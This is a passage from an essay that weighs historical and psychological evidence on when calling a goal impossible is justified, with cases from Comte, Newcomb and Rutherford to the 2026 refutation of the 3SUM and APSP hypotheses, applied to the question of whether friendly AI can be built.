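Without evidence of these kinds, the claim doesn't help anyone choose. For two thousand years, geometers could have been told that trisecting an angle was either forbidden or achievable, and they would have learned nothing. A person deciding whether to spend a career on a goal wants to know how likely it is that the goal is allowed. Barnum makes a closely related criticism of Deutsch, who, like Popper, rejects induction. Barnum finds this "deeply problematic" if it means that evidence can't make a general statement more probable. Someone who took that view would have trouble saying that forty years of steady progress on a problem made success more likely.

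Barnum also argues that fallibilism, which Deutsch accepts, undermines some of Deutsch's claims about quantum theory. Fallibilism is the view that even our best theories may be false. The same point applies to goals that no known law forbids, because an unknown law might forbid them.

Even pessimists can use this argument. If every regularity has an explanation, then a long series of failures by competent people has one too. It could be an undiscovered law, but it could equally be that they all lacked the same idea.

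I would not dismiss the claim, though, and neither do its critics.

It gives people a reason to ask anyone who calls a goal impossible which law forbids it. Deutsch points out in his 2012 paper that an inventor of perpetual motion machines who knows only that an axle exerts too little torque may waste much more time than one who knows the conservation law. The science writer John Horgan, who gave the book what he called a rave review, recalls in Scientific American's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that he often found himself agreeing with Deutsch, "or at the very least hoping that he's right".

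### How "I see no way" becomes "it cannot be done"

People often call a goal impossible without having any law in mind, which is Yudkowsky's other sense of the word. Psychologists have studied a simple version of this judgment in children.

Shtulman and Carey (2007), in *Improbable or impossible?*, asked 48 children aged four to eight and 16 adults whether certain events could happen in real life. Some were ordinary, such as eating an apple, and some were impossible, such as turning applesauce back into an apple. Others were strange but possible, such as drinking onion juice or keeping a zebra as a pet. The children agreed with the adults that the impossible events could not happen. But the four- to six-year-olds mostly said the same about the strange events, and even eight-year-olds accepted those much less often than adults did, according to Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026), in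 *Denying the possible*, a review of this research. Three further experiments that asked the question in different ways found the same tendency.

Shtulman and Carey concluded that young children can't imagine how an event could come about and mistake this inability for evidence that it couldn't. Other researchers have repeated the main finding many times, including in China and Iran.

Children can sometimes tell the unlikely from the impossible. Shown a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one, they generally understand that someone could pull out the red one without looking. Stahl and Feigenson (2024), in *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable*, tested 335 two- and three-year-olds and found that they learned better after seeing an impossible event than after an improbable one. The possible outcomes with the marbles are all in plain view, whereas with onion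 juice a child has to think up a way for it to happen, as an adult does when facing a goal with no known method.

But failing to think of a way can't be the whole explanation. In one experiment that Goulding and colleagues describe, six- and seven-year-olds had to explain how strange events could happen. They suggested ways, such as getting a peacock from a pet shop, but then overwhelmingly denied that the events could happen.

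Another explanation is that people judge whether something is possible by looking for a precedent. Children who hear about a person with a pet elephant become more willing to accept a pet zebra. Learning how a juicer works did not by itself make children accept cauliflower juice, but it helped when the example used to explain it was pickle juice instead of apple juice. Neither explanation accounts for children who say that nobody can lie to a parent, since many of them have done it. Some psychologists therefore think that young children don't fully separate what can't happen from what shouldn't.

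Adults show some of this too. Under time pressure, they more often call immoral acts impossible, but their answers about improbable events don't change. Adults who find a wider range of strange behaviour morally acceptable also tend to expect more from technology, such as teleporting an object to a distant place.

Adults seem to rely on precedent when they judge how long people can live. They usually agree that someone could reach 120 but not 200. Goulding and colleagues doubt that most people know of any biological obstacle to reaching 200. More likely, they have heard of people who lived a little past 100 and of nobody who came near 200.

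Goulding and Friedman (2021), in *Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events*, tested this idea more directly. They gave American adults a list of 80 events, including 14 that might become possible in future. Fifty-six people rated from 1 to 5 whether each event could ever happen, and another 64 rated whether they had heard of it, or something similar, happening. The events' average ratings on the two questions were closely correlated (r = 0.92).

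Much of that is unsurprising, because people are familiar with eating apples but not with anything like eating lightning. The correlation for the 18 events that people found neither plainly impossible nor plainly familiar is more informative. It was 0.61, so similarity accounts for a little over a third of the variation in those events' possibility ratings. Goulding and Friedman suggest, for example, that a brain transplant may seem possible because it resembles a heart transplant. But they measured only averages across groups, and did not test whether learning of a similar event changes an adult's mind.

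People's judgments also depend on which answers they can choose from. Khan and Starmans questioned 240 children aged five to eight and 550 adults. At every age, people called fewer events impossible when they could choose "possible, but unlikely" instead of just "possible". So some people who say "impossible" may only mean that they don't expect something to happen. An option such as "nobody knows how" might have a similar effect on discussions of technology, though no one tested this in these studies.

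### Experts and technical goals

None of these experiments tested experts on problems in their own field. The participants were children and members of the public, who gave quick answers about things like pets and juice. An engineer assessing a reactor may have months, calculations, and colleagues to check them. The researchers also knew, or thought they knew, the right answers, but nobody knows whether friendly AI can be built.

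The experiments also can't show how often a verdict of "impossible" is wrong. Psychologists chose the strange events because they are possible, so the only mistake anyone could make about them was to call them impossible. The children were right about the impossible events. An expert who says "impossible" too readily will still usually be right if most of the proposals the expert reviews can't work.

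The children's mistake resembles the one that Yudkowsky attributes to newcomers in a field. Goulding and colleagues point out that a child who lacks the relevant knowledge may feel confident that something is impossible, and so may see no reason to think again. The same could happen to an adult, but that is a guess.

The researchers may have made the mistake themselves. Goulding and Friedman used "a person living for a thousand years" as an attention check and excluded participants who did not rate it as unlikely ever to happen. No known law of physics forbids such a life. Goulding and colleagues describe turning lead into gold as physically impossible, but it is impossible only by chemical methods. A lead nucleus that loses three protons becomes gold, and in 2025 physicists at CERN reported that near misses between lead nuclei had produced about 86 billion gold nuclei, weighing less than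 30 trillionths of a gram in total. The psychologists were writing outside their own field, so neither example is evidence of how well biologists judge the limits of ageing or nuclear physicists judge whether lead can become gold.

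## The record of things once called impossible

The psychologists did not test experts on their own subjects, but some experts have published their reasons for calling something in their field impossible. The best-known of these verdicts were wrong, and people who collect them usually tell the same story, in which an inventor disproves a stuffy authority. The original texts contain several kinds of argument, and some of the verdicts have not been overturned.

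### No method in sight

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte, in *Cours de philosophie positive*, tried to define what astronomers could ever learn about the stars. He thought they could determine the stars' shapes, distances, sizes and motions, but could never "by any means" study their chemical composition or find out their average temperatures. He reasoned that sight is the only sense that reaches the stars, so any question that visual observation can't settle could never be answered.

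The quotation is genuine, but people who repeat it leave out the caution in the rest of the lesson. Comte called it rash to fix the limits of knowledge exactly. He described a person ignorant of mathematics who cannot believe anyone could measure the distance to a planet, and a half-educated one who accepts the distances but denies anyone could weigh the Sun. His own rule was to call a question answerable if it clearly depends only on visual observation, to call it hopeless if it clearly needs something else, and to suspend judgement if neither is clear.

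Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight by 1814, but nobody knew what they meant. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element absorbs and emits light at its own set of wavelengths. Five years later William Huggins and William Miller reported sodium, iron and other familiar elements in bright stars. Spectroscopy is a kind of visual observation, according to a page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, so Comte's premise about sight survived. When he could not see how light might carry chemical information, he should have suspended judgement by his own rule instead of concluding that it didn't.

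In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the American astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that astronomers could identify the gases in a distant blazing object as readily as a chemist analyses an ordinary substance. He was much less hopeful about aircraft, arguing that a flying machine able to carry even one person "requires the discovery of some new metal or some new force".

Newcomb's most famous sentence appears in an essay in his 1906 collection, *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. He thought it as well demonstrated as any physical fact that no "combination of known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could make a practicable machine for flying people long distances. He says in the preface that the essay came mainly from the magazine *The Independent*. Today in Science History dates the magazine article to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers'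 first powered flight.

This quotation is genuine too, but people who shorten it to "flight is impossible" drop the word "known", which Newcomb used three times. He also named discoveries that would change his mind, such as a substance a hundred times as strong as steel or a way to reverse gravity.

Newcomb cited a law of nature. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice as much. He expected the first successful flyer to be made by a watchmaker and to lift nothing heavier than an insect. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to machines built on the same model. Newcomb acknowledged this when Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that many small machines could be combined instead. A bigger machine can also have thinner wings or a better engine for its weight.

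The rest of his case was a list of problems he could not solve. An aeroplane stays up only by moving, so he asked how a pilot could stop without falling. He had never seen a convincing answer, even on paper. He suggested that flight might turn out to be impossible, like trisecting the angle, but he had no proof like the one the geometers had.

The Wrights' machine was made of spruce, cloth and wire, with a petrol engine of about 12 horsepower. Its longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered only 260 metres, but by October 1905 they had flown 39 kilometres without landing. They added knowledge of how to balance and steer, and better measurements of wings and propellers, but they needed no new metal or force. So Newcomb's claim was wrong even as he had worded it. In 1911 Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted his sentence to celebrate a journey between those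 cities. It also said that he had branded the flying machine "a mechanical absurdity", which goes further than his own words.

It is less clear that Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, was wrong to dismiss atomic power. On 11 September 1933 he told a meeting of the British Association in Leicester about experiments in which John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split light nuclei with a beam of protons. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reproduces the next day's *Times* report. Rutherford said that a single proton might release much more energy than it carried, but "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He added that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine".

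He was right about the beam. Splitting a lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts (the usual unit of energy for single particles). If each proton carries 250,000 electronvolts and one in a billion hits its target, the beam uses about 14 million times as much energy as the split nuclei release.

Rutherford seems to have said "moonshine", but reporters disagreed about the rest of the sentence. "Merest moonshine", which some people attribute to him, is a paraphrase by the reporter for *Nature*, in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933). Today in Science History gives a version in which he calls the energy from breaking down the atom "a very poor kind of thing". When the story reached New Zealand, a 56-word item in the Evening Star, *Marsh of Science* (1933), turned his remark about a wasteful beam into a claim that experiments had proved the hope of releasing the atom's energy "to be moonshine".

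Within weeks, Leo Szilard thought of a way around this problem. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two or more, each could strike another nucleus, and the reaction could continue without a beam. Szilard knew of no element that behaved like this. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that neutrons split uranium. Each split releases about 200 million electronvolts and two or three neutrons. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, five years after Rutherford's death.

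The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford saw the danger and deliberately played down atomic energy to delay a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says that he feared its release before people had learned to live in peace, and *Nature*'s report of the talk calls the neutron "a very powerful weapon of research". This evidence makes it unlikely that he thought the subject closed, but it only weakly supports a deliberate deception. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's famous dismissal of atomic energy should not be counted as an expert misjudgement.

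### Rockets in a vacuum

On 13 January 1920 an editorial in the *New York Times* mocked the physicist Robert Goddard, who had calculated that a rocket could reach the Moon. The editorial said that once the rocket left the air, further explosions would neither speed it up nor keep it going, and that to claim otherwise was "to deny a fundamental law of dynamics". This was Newton's law that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, and the editorial's argument was that a rocket in space would have nothing to react against.

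The law is true, but the writer applied it to the wrong pair of objects. A rocket pushes on its own exhaust, and the exhaust pushes back. A gun recoils for the same reason, and it doesn't have to wait for the bullet to hit anything. If a rocket throws gas out at speed u, and its mass falls from m₀ to m₁ as it burns fuel, its speed increases by

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Air appears nowhere in the formula. With an exhaust speed of 2.4 kilometres a second, about the best Goddard had measured, escaping the Earth at 11.2 kilometres a second takes a starting mass some 106 times the final mass, before any allowance for gravity and air resistance. That is a serious engineering problem, but it has nothing to do with the vacuum.

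Goddard had shown by experiment in 1916 that a rocket produces thrust in a near-vacuum, as Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor* recounts. In *That Moon Rocket Proposition*, Goddard (1921) reported that the thrust was greater at one fifteen-hundredth of normal air pressure than in ordinary air. Air reduces thrust because it presses on the mouth of the nozzle.

The full editorial, reproduced in *In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums*, differs slightly from its reputation, since it accepts that a rocket which gained enough speed inside the atmosphere "may reach the moon". Smithsonian magazine quotes the statement that Goddard does not know the relation of action to reaction, but leaves out the words "to say that would be absurd". Those words were sarcastic, so the shortened quotation keeps the writer's meaning. The newspaper printed a correction on 17 July 1969,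 while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon, and Popular Science's *New York Times to NASA* (2009) reprints it.

A careless check would not have caught the error in the *Times* editorial, because the law it cited was sound. The writer's mistake was in applying that law to the rocket, a step the editorial didn't spell out. In the case against perpetual motion, anyone can follow the corresponding steps and calculate how much energy or entropy is missing. The editorial offered no calculation, and a student who tried one would have found the error.

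### Two verdicts that have held

Physicists also say that nobody can send a signal faster than light. In 1907 Albert Einstein showed what would follow if someone could. Suppose a signal travels at speed u and takes a time t to arrive. According to relativity, an observer moving the same way at speed v measures that time as

t′ = t(1 − uv/c²)/√(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. If u is twice c, v is 90% of c and t is one second, t′ comes to about −1.8 seconds, so for this observer the signal arrives before it leaves. Suppose the observer meets the signal as it arrives and replies with one that is just as fast by the observer's own measurements. The reply gets back about 0.45 seconds before the original sender sent anything. Einstein did not think this was a logical contradiction, but he thought it clashed so completely with experience that it ruled such signals out. The impossibility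 is physical, and it depends on relativity being true.

Experiments have tested whether anything can travel faster than light. In September 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN, 730 kilometres away, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Most physicists expected a mistake, and the team traced most of the discrepancy to a badly connected optical cable. Later measurements of the neutrinos' speed agreed with the speed of light.

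In 1982 the physicist Nick Herbert proposed a way to send signals faster than light using pairs of linked photons. Measuring the polarisation of one photon, the direction in which its light vibrates, affects what someone can predict about the other, however far away it is. The sender would choose between two kinds of measurement. The receiver cannot tell from a single photon which kind the sender chose, so Herbert proposed copying the photon many times in a laser and measuring the copies. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, showed that the copying step fails. A machine that perfectly copies photons polarised vertically or horizontally cannot also copy diagonal ones. Quantum mechanics treats a diagonal photon as a combination of the other two, so the machine would turn it into a linked pair instead of two separate diagonal photons.

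The no-cloning theorem is now a basic part of quantum information theory. Crease argues that serious physicists who look for loopholes in such bans end up clarifying the foundations of their field, and Herbert's failure is a good example. Asher Peres, one of the referees, later said he had recommended publishing Herbert's paper, although he was sure it was wrong, because he expected that finding the error would be useful.

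Trisecting the angle is a mathematical impossibility, so no experiment bears on it. With a straightedge and compass, a geometer can add, subtract, multiply and divide lengths, and take square roots. Any length made this way satisfies an equation with whole-number coefficients whose lowest possible degree is 1, 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of two. Trisecting an angle of 60° would produce one of 20°, and with it the length x = 2 cos 20°, which satisfies

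x³ − 3x − 1 = 0

This equation does not factor into simpler ones with whole-number coefficients, so x satisfies no such equation of degree less than 3. Since 3 is not a power of two, nobody can construct the length with straightedge and compass. Wantzel gave this argument in 1837. The Paris Academy had resolved in 1775, before there was a proof, to stop examining trisections and perpetual motion machines.

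The theorem forbids only an exact trisection. Repeated halving gives 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on of an angle, and these fractions add up to 1/3. After ten terms of this sum, a geometer with perfect instruments would miss a third of 60° by less than a tenth of a second of arc, roughly the width of a coin seen from 50 kilometres. The ancient Greeks could therefore have trisected an angle accurately enough for practical purposes. Newcomb called the proof "a triumph second only to what the solution itself would have been".

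### Gold from lead

Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold. In 1789 the chemist Antoine Lavoisier listed both metals as elements, by which he meant substances that nobody had yet managed to break down. He was careful to leave open the possibility that someone would find a way. During the next century, however, many chemists came to treat atoms as unchangeable.

The people who called it impossible to turn one element into another had good evidence, but it came from chemistry. A chemical reaction rearranges the outer electrons of atoms and involves a few electronvolts per atom. An element's identity depends on the number of protons in its nucleus, and knocking a single proton out of lead takes about 8 million electronvolts, far more than any furnace or acid can supply.

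Radioactive elements were found to change into other elements by themselves. Lord Kelvin accepted this for radium in 1904 but then rejected it. According to *Atomic Transmutation*, the physicist Oliver Lodge suggested in a letter to *The Times* that reading the evidence would change Kelvin's mind; Kelvin replied that he had read Rutherford's book and remained unconvinced. In 1919 Rutherford reported that nitrogen gave off protons when he bombarded it with fast particles. Later photographs showed that the nitrogen had become oxygen.

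Gold followed in 1941, when physicists at Harvard made radioactive forms of it from mercury. In May 2025, CERN's announcement *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* reported a measurement of gold made from lead in the Large Hadron Collider. The ALICE team's paper, *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb-Pb collisions at √sNN = 5.02 TeV* (2024), calls this conversion the dream of medieval alchemists come true. When two lead nuclei pass close to each other at nearly the speed of light without touching, their electric fields act like a very short burst of light, which can knock out the three protons that separate lead from gold. The team counted the ejected protons with detectors close to the beam line.

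The Large Hadron Collider turned lead into 29 trillionths of a gram of gold in its runs of 2015 to 2018. At that rate, making one gram would take about 140 billion years, or ten times the age of the universe. TechSpot reports that upgrades have since nearly doubled the output. The gold hit the machine's walls and broke up within a fraction of a second, according to the Wigner Research Centre in Hungary.

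Fusion reactors may one day make gold from mercury in quantity. Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi (2025), in *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons*, propose putting mercury-198 around a fusion reactor. A fast neutron knocks another neutron out of the nucleus, leaving mercury-197, which decays into stable gold within days. They work for a fusion company, and their simulations give about two tonnes of gold a year for each gigawatt of heat. This estimate is not absurd, since a gigawatt of deuterium-tritium fusion produces about 10²⁸ neutrons a year, enough to make some 3.7 tonnes if every one yielded a gold atom. *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors* (2026) extends the idea to heavier isotopes of mercury, which would lose one neutron after another until they became mercury-197.

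Both proposals need a working fusion power plant, which nobody has built. For now, transmutation is useless as a source of gold, and whether it ever becomes profitable depends on the cost of neutrons.

### Two barriers that nobody had proved

Computer scientists also rely on limits that they believe but haven't proved. Two of the best known failed in October 2026.

The first of these concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 1, 2, 5, 9, the numbers −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, so a list ten times as long takes about a hundred times as long to check. The other problem, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest route between every pair of places on a map. The classical methods take about n³ steps for n places.

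After decades of work, people had improved the methods for 3SUM and APSP only by factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. Researchers therefore hypothesized that no method solves 3SUM in n^(2−ε) steps, or APSP in n^(3−ε) steps, for any fixed ε above zero, and they used these two hypotheses to explain why other problems were hard. Vassilevska Williams and Williams showed in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems* that APSP belongs to a group of problems that can either all be solved in n^(3−ε) steps for some fixed ε above zero, or none can. A researcher who couldn't find a faster method for one of those problems could cite the APSP hypothesis as the reason and stop looking.

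As late as February 2026, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, including Virginia Vassilevska Williams, called the 3SUM hypothesis "central" and the problem a "long-standing barrier" in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* (2026). Eight months later, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm and checked the main results in the proof-checking language Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm and worked out further consequences.

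The improvement is tiny: the exponent for 3SUM falls from 2 to 1.9992, and for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n². It falls to half of n² only when the list has about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. In practice the new method would be far slower than the old one, because the exponents leave out an enormous constant factor. But the hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponent, however small, so these results refute both.

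The algorithm computes selected entries in the product of two tables of numbers. One table has N rows and D columns, and the other has D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N. The full product has N² entries, of which only N²/√D are wanted. Computing these one at a time takes about N²√D steps, and fast methods for the whole product take slightly more than N². Alman and Vassilevska Williams start from a fast method from 1982 that breaks the product into smaller and smaller pieces, and they skip every piece that no wanted entry needs. The wanted entries share so many pieces that the total falls to about N²/D^0.063 steps, for D up to N^(1/18). They had tried the same idea before with other formulas for multiplying tables, and it had not worked.

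Earlier researchers had translated 3SUM and APSP into problems about finding triangles in networks, which in turn become problems about such tables. They did this to show that the triangle problems were hard. Once there was a faster method for the triangle problem, the same translations gave faster methods for 3SUM, APSP and dozens of other problems.

The new algorithm did not overturn any theorem. Mathematicians had proved, for instance, that any method for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) that only adds and compares route lengths in certain fixed ways needs about n³ steps, and that a restricted kind of comparison method for 3SUM needs about n². These proofs still hold because they don't cover methods like the new algorithm, which removes the numbers' sizes and counts triangles by multiplying matrices. There had been a hint that the restrictions mattered, since 3SUM methods allowed slightly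 richer comparisons needed only about n log² n of them.

Theorems of the form "if the 3SUM hypothesis is true, this problem is hard" are also still true, but they are no longer a reason to think the problem is hard. For example, nobody now has good evidence on whether finding three points in a line among n points takes about n² steps. Other unproved limits have not been refuted, including the one for 4SUM, the same problem with four numbers.

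In this report's terms, the two hypotheses had always been cases of no known method. The researchers who stated them knew that and called them hypotheses, but their status was easy to forget when so much other work depended on them.

### Clarke's first law

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke drew a rule from cases like Comte's and Newcomb's. He wrote that if "a distinguished but elderly scientist" says that something is possible, "he is almost certainly right", but "when he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong." Clarke added that in physics, mathematics and astronautics "elderly" means over thirty.

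Clarke attributed the errors to two kinds of failure. In a failure of nerve, the prophet has all the relevant facts but can't accept the conclusion they lead to. Clarke reasonably put Newcomb in this group, since the Wrights needed no unknown force. In a failure of imagination, which Clarke illustrated with Comte and Rutherford, the prophet reasons correctly from the known facts but won't admit that vital undiscovered ones might exist. Neither description quite fits the *Times* editorial, whose writer was confident but got the physics wrong.

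Clarke's law is a joke with some sense in it, but Clarke took his examples from famous mistakes and gave no count of cases to support "very probably". Nothing in the law depends on the scientist's reasons, so it would also apply to an elderly physicist who rejects a perpetual motion machine. Isaac Asimov noticed the problem and in 1977 proposed a corollary that when the public rallies fervently behind an idea that distinguished but elderly scientists reject, the scientists are probably right after all.

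### How often forecasts come true

In a 1976 study, George Wise scored 1,556 predictions about technology that Americans had made between 1890 and 1940. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Expertise made little difference to accuracy, and predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they called very likely to arrive before 2000. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had arrived on time, though the figure was about 80% for computing and communications. Kahn and Wiener expected too much, which is the opposite of Newcomb's mistake. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti judged forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 to be quite accurate, especially for information technology.

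A 2013 study by Shannon Fye and colleagues assessed separately whether predicted events happened and when. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave the most accurate timing. Expert forecasts had the largest share of events that eventually happened. This mildly supports the first half of Clarke's law, which is about what scientists call possible.

None of these studies reports a separate score for claims of impossibility. Wise's predictions of no change come closest, but expecting people to keep travelling by train is different from saying that they can't fly. Claims of impossibility are also hard to score because they have no deadline. Kahn and Wiener's innovations had one, so Albright could mark each right or wrong. A single success refutes a claim of impossibility, but without a proof, no one can ever mark it correct. A researcher could count how many such claims survive fifty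 years, but that would measure whether people managed the thing in that time, which is a question about practical impossibility.

The table sorts the cases by the argument that people gave at the time.

| Case | Argument given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry of the stars (Comte, 1835) | No known method: sight shows only shapes and motions | Wrong within 30 years |
| Long flights by people (Newcomb, 1903) | No known method with known materials and forces | Wrong by 1905 |
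| Atomic power (Rutherford, 1933) | No known method: particle beams waste energy | Right about beams, wrong about power by 1942 |
| Rockets in a vacuum (*New York Times*, 1920) | A law of physics, misapplied | Wrong when printed, corrected in 1969 |
| Signals faster than light (Einstein, 1907) | A law of physics | Has held |
| Trisecting any angle with straightedge and compass (Wantzel, 1837) | A theorem | Holds permanently for exact constructions with those tools |
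| Lead into gold (chemists, 19th century) | A rule drawn from chemical experiments | Holds for chemistry; nuclear physics allows it, so far in useless amounts |
| 3SUM in fewer than about n² steps | An unproved hypothesis | Refuted in 2026, exponent 1.9992 |
| APSP in fewer than about n³ steps | An unproved hypothesis | Refuted in 2026, exponent 2.9995 |

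## How far the record should change a judgement

Of the nine verdicts in the table above, only Einstein's and Wantzel's have held without qualification. This doesn't show that experts who call a goal impossible are usually wrong, because the nine are not a fair sample. People retell these cases because the outcomes were surprising, and hardly anyone retells the story of a proposal that came to nothing after an expert dismissed it.

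### Which cases people remember

Remmelt Ellen, the program coordinator of AI Safety Camp, uses this point against optimism about AI. Ellen argues that most engineering problems anyone could specify have no solution, but people mostly hear about the ones somebody solved or is still working on. Ellen suggests searching the web for "impossible problems" to see how much people prefer the ones that turned out to be possible.

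An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. (The probabilities in the calculations below are also invented, except where a source is named.) Suppose experts call 1,000 goals impossible and people later achieve 50 of them. If people remember 80% of the successes and 5% of the failures, they remember 40 successes and about 48 failures. Successes then make up 46% of the remembered cases but only 5% of all cases. Selective memory has multiplied the odds of success by 80/5, or 16. Dividing the odds by the ratio of the two rates of remembering would correct this, but nobody has measured those rates.

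Forecasters of mathematics have run into the same problem. In 2010 *New Scientist* published an estimate that mathematicians had about a 50% chance of settling the "P versus NP" question by 2024. This question asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The estimate was based on how long 18 famous problems had taken to solve, and a reader objected that it left out all the unsolved ones. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) therefore used 144 conjectures, of which 60 were settled and 84 were still open. Their best guess for the chance of settling P versus NP by 2024 was 41%, and the question is still open.

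Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list was also missing many quick successes, because conjectures settled within a few years seldom become famous. Selective memory can therefore make problems look harder than they are, as well as easier.

Remmelt Ellen offers a different set of cases for comparison, a list of quests that failed. People tried to build perpetual motion machines, to square the circle, double the cube and trisect the angle with straightedge and compass, and to find a formal system for mathematics that is consistent, complete and decidable. Engineers wanted a database spread over many computers that stays consistent and available even when connections break. Ellen's last example is a theory of local variables that unites general relativity with quantum mechanics. A founder's confidence that a problem is solvable is weak evidence, since the mathematician David Hilbert declared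 in 1930, "We must know. We will know!" when Kurt Gödel had already found the theorem that showed Hilbert's programme could not succeed.

The list shows that brilliant people can spend decades on something impossible, but not how often this happens, because Ellen chose the cases by their outcome, just as admirers of the Wright brothers do. One entry is doubtful, because Bell's theorem excludes only certain theories of local hidden variables, and nobody has proved that relativity and quantum mechanics can't be united in some other way. The database is impossible only if every answer must be prompt and current, and companies run useful ones by accepting that some answers will be late or slightly out of date.

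Both lists leave out goals that people abandoned without learning whether they were possible. From 1962 to 1983, for example, the US government tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding their clouds with silver iodide. It stopped with neither a working method nor a proof that none exists. Friendly AI and an end to ageing also lack both today, and such cases are the hardest to count.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

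A proof of impossibility gives a goal no chance at all, provided that the proof is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what to believe when one can't be sure of that. They were concerned with reports that particle accelerators were almost certain not to destroy the Earth, but their formula applies to any event X and any argument about it:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

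Here A means that the argument is sound, and P(X|A) is the chance of the event X if it is. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, similarly separates how confident we should be in a conclusion if the argument for it is sound from how confident we should be in the argument.

Suppose a proof gives a goal zero chance, we are 95% sure that the proof is sound, and the goal would have a 30% chance if it weren't. The goal's overall chance is then 0 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5%.

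Now suppose that experts have only searched for a method, and report that none of the methods they know will work. Suppose also that the goal has a 20% chance if they are right, since someone may still find a new method, and a 40% chance if they have misjudged a known one. The table shows how the goal's overall chance changes as confidence in each argument rises.

| Confidence that the argument is sound | Goal's chance, given the proof | Goal's chance, given the failed search |
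|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 24% |
| 95% | 1.5% | 21% |
| 99.9% | 0.03% | 20% |

If a proof rules out a goal, the goal is achievable only if the proof contains a mistake, so careful checking can bring its chance arbitrarily close to zero. Checking a failed search cannot bring that chance below 20%, because the experts never excluded methods they hadn't thought of in their report.

How often arguments fail is partly an empirical question. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also discuss a safety analysis for an accelerator at Brookhaven, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion a year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake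 would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people can only observe a planet that has survived.

These error rates should not be applied to every proof. A person with a calculator can sort a thousand odd numbers into primes and non-primes with hardly a mistake, and generations of students have checked the proof about trisecting angles. The 30% in the example also needs a reason, because even if someone found a mistake in one argument against perpetual motion, a working machine would still be very unlikely.

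Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts: an adequate background theory, a model that represents the case at hand, and correct calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because he knew nothing of radioactive heat. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had left one of the reactions out of their model.

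Most impossibility arguments about AI are weakest where they model the real goal. Suppose we are 99.9% sure of Rice's theorem and 99.9% sure of the logic that follows from it, but only 20% sure that "no method can check every program" is a fair model of "nobody can build one safe AI". The argument is then about 20% likely to be sound. If the goal has a 30% chance of success when the argument is unsound and none when it is sound, its overall chance is 24%. A rigorous theorem that fits the goal badly may therefore be no stronger evidence than a failed search.

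Independent arguments can reduce the remaining doubt. If two proofs each have a 5% chance of being unsound, and their possible mistakes are unrelated, there is only a 0.25% chance that both are unsound. The goal's chance then falls from 1.5% to less than 0.1%. But if most of the doubt comes from a premise that both proofs share, and that premise has a 4% chance of being false, the goal's chance stays above 1.2%, however many more proofs start from the same premise. The cosmological arguments against eternal life share such a premise, since they all treat a mind as a finite system that processes information.

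### What a long failure is worth

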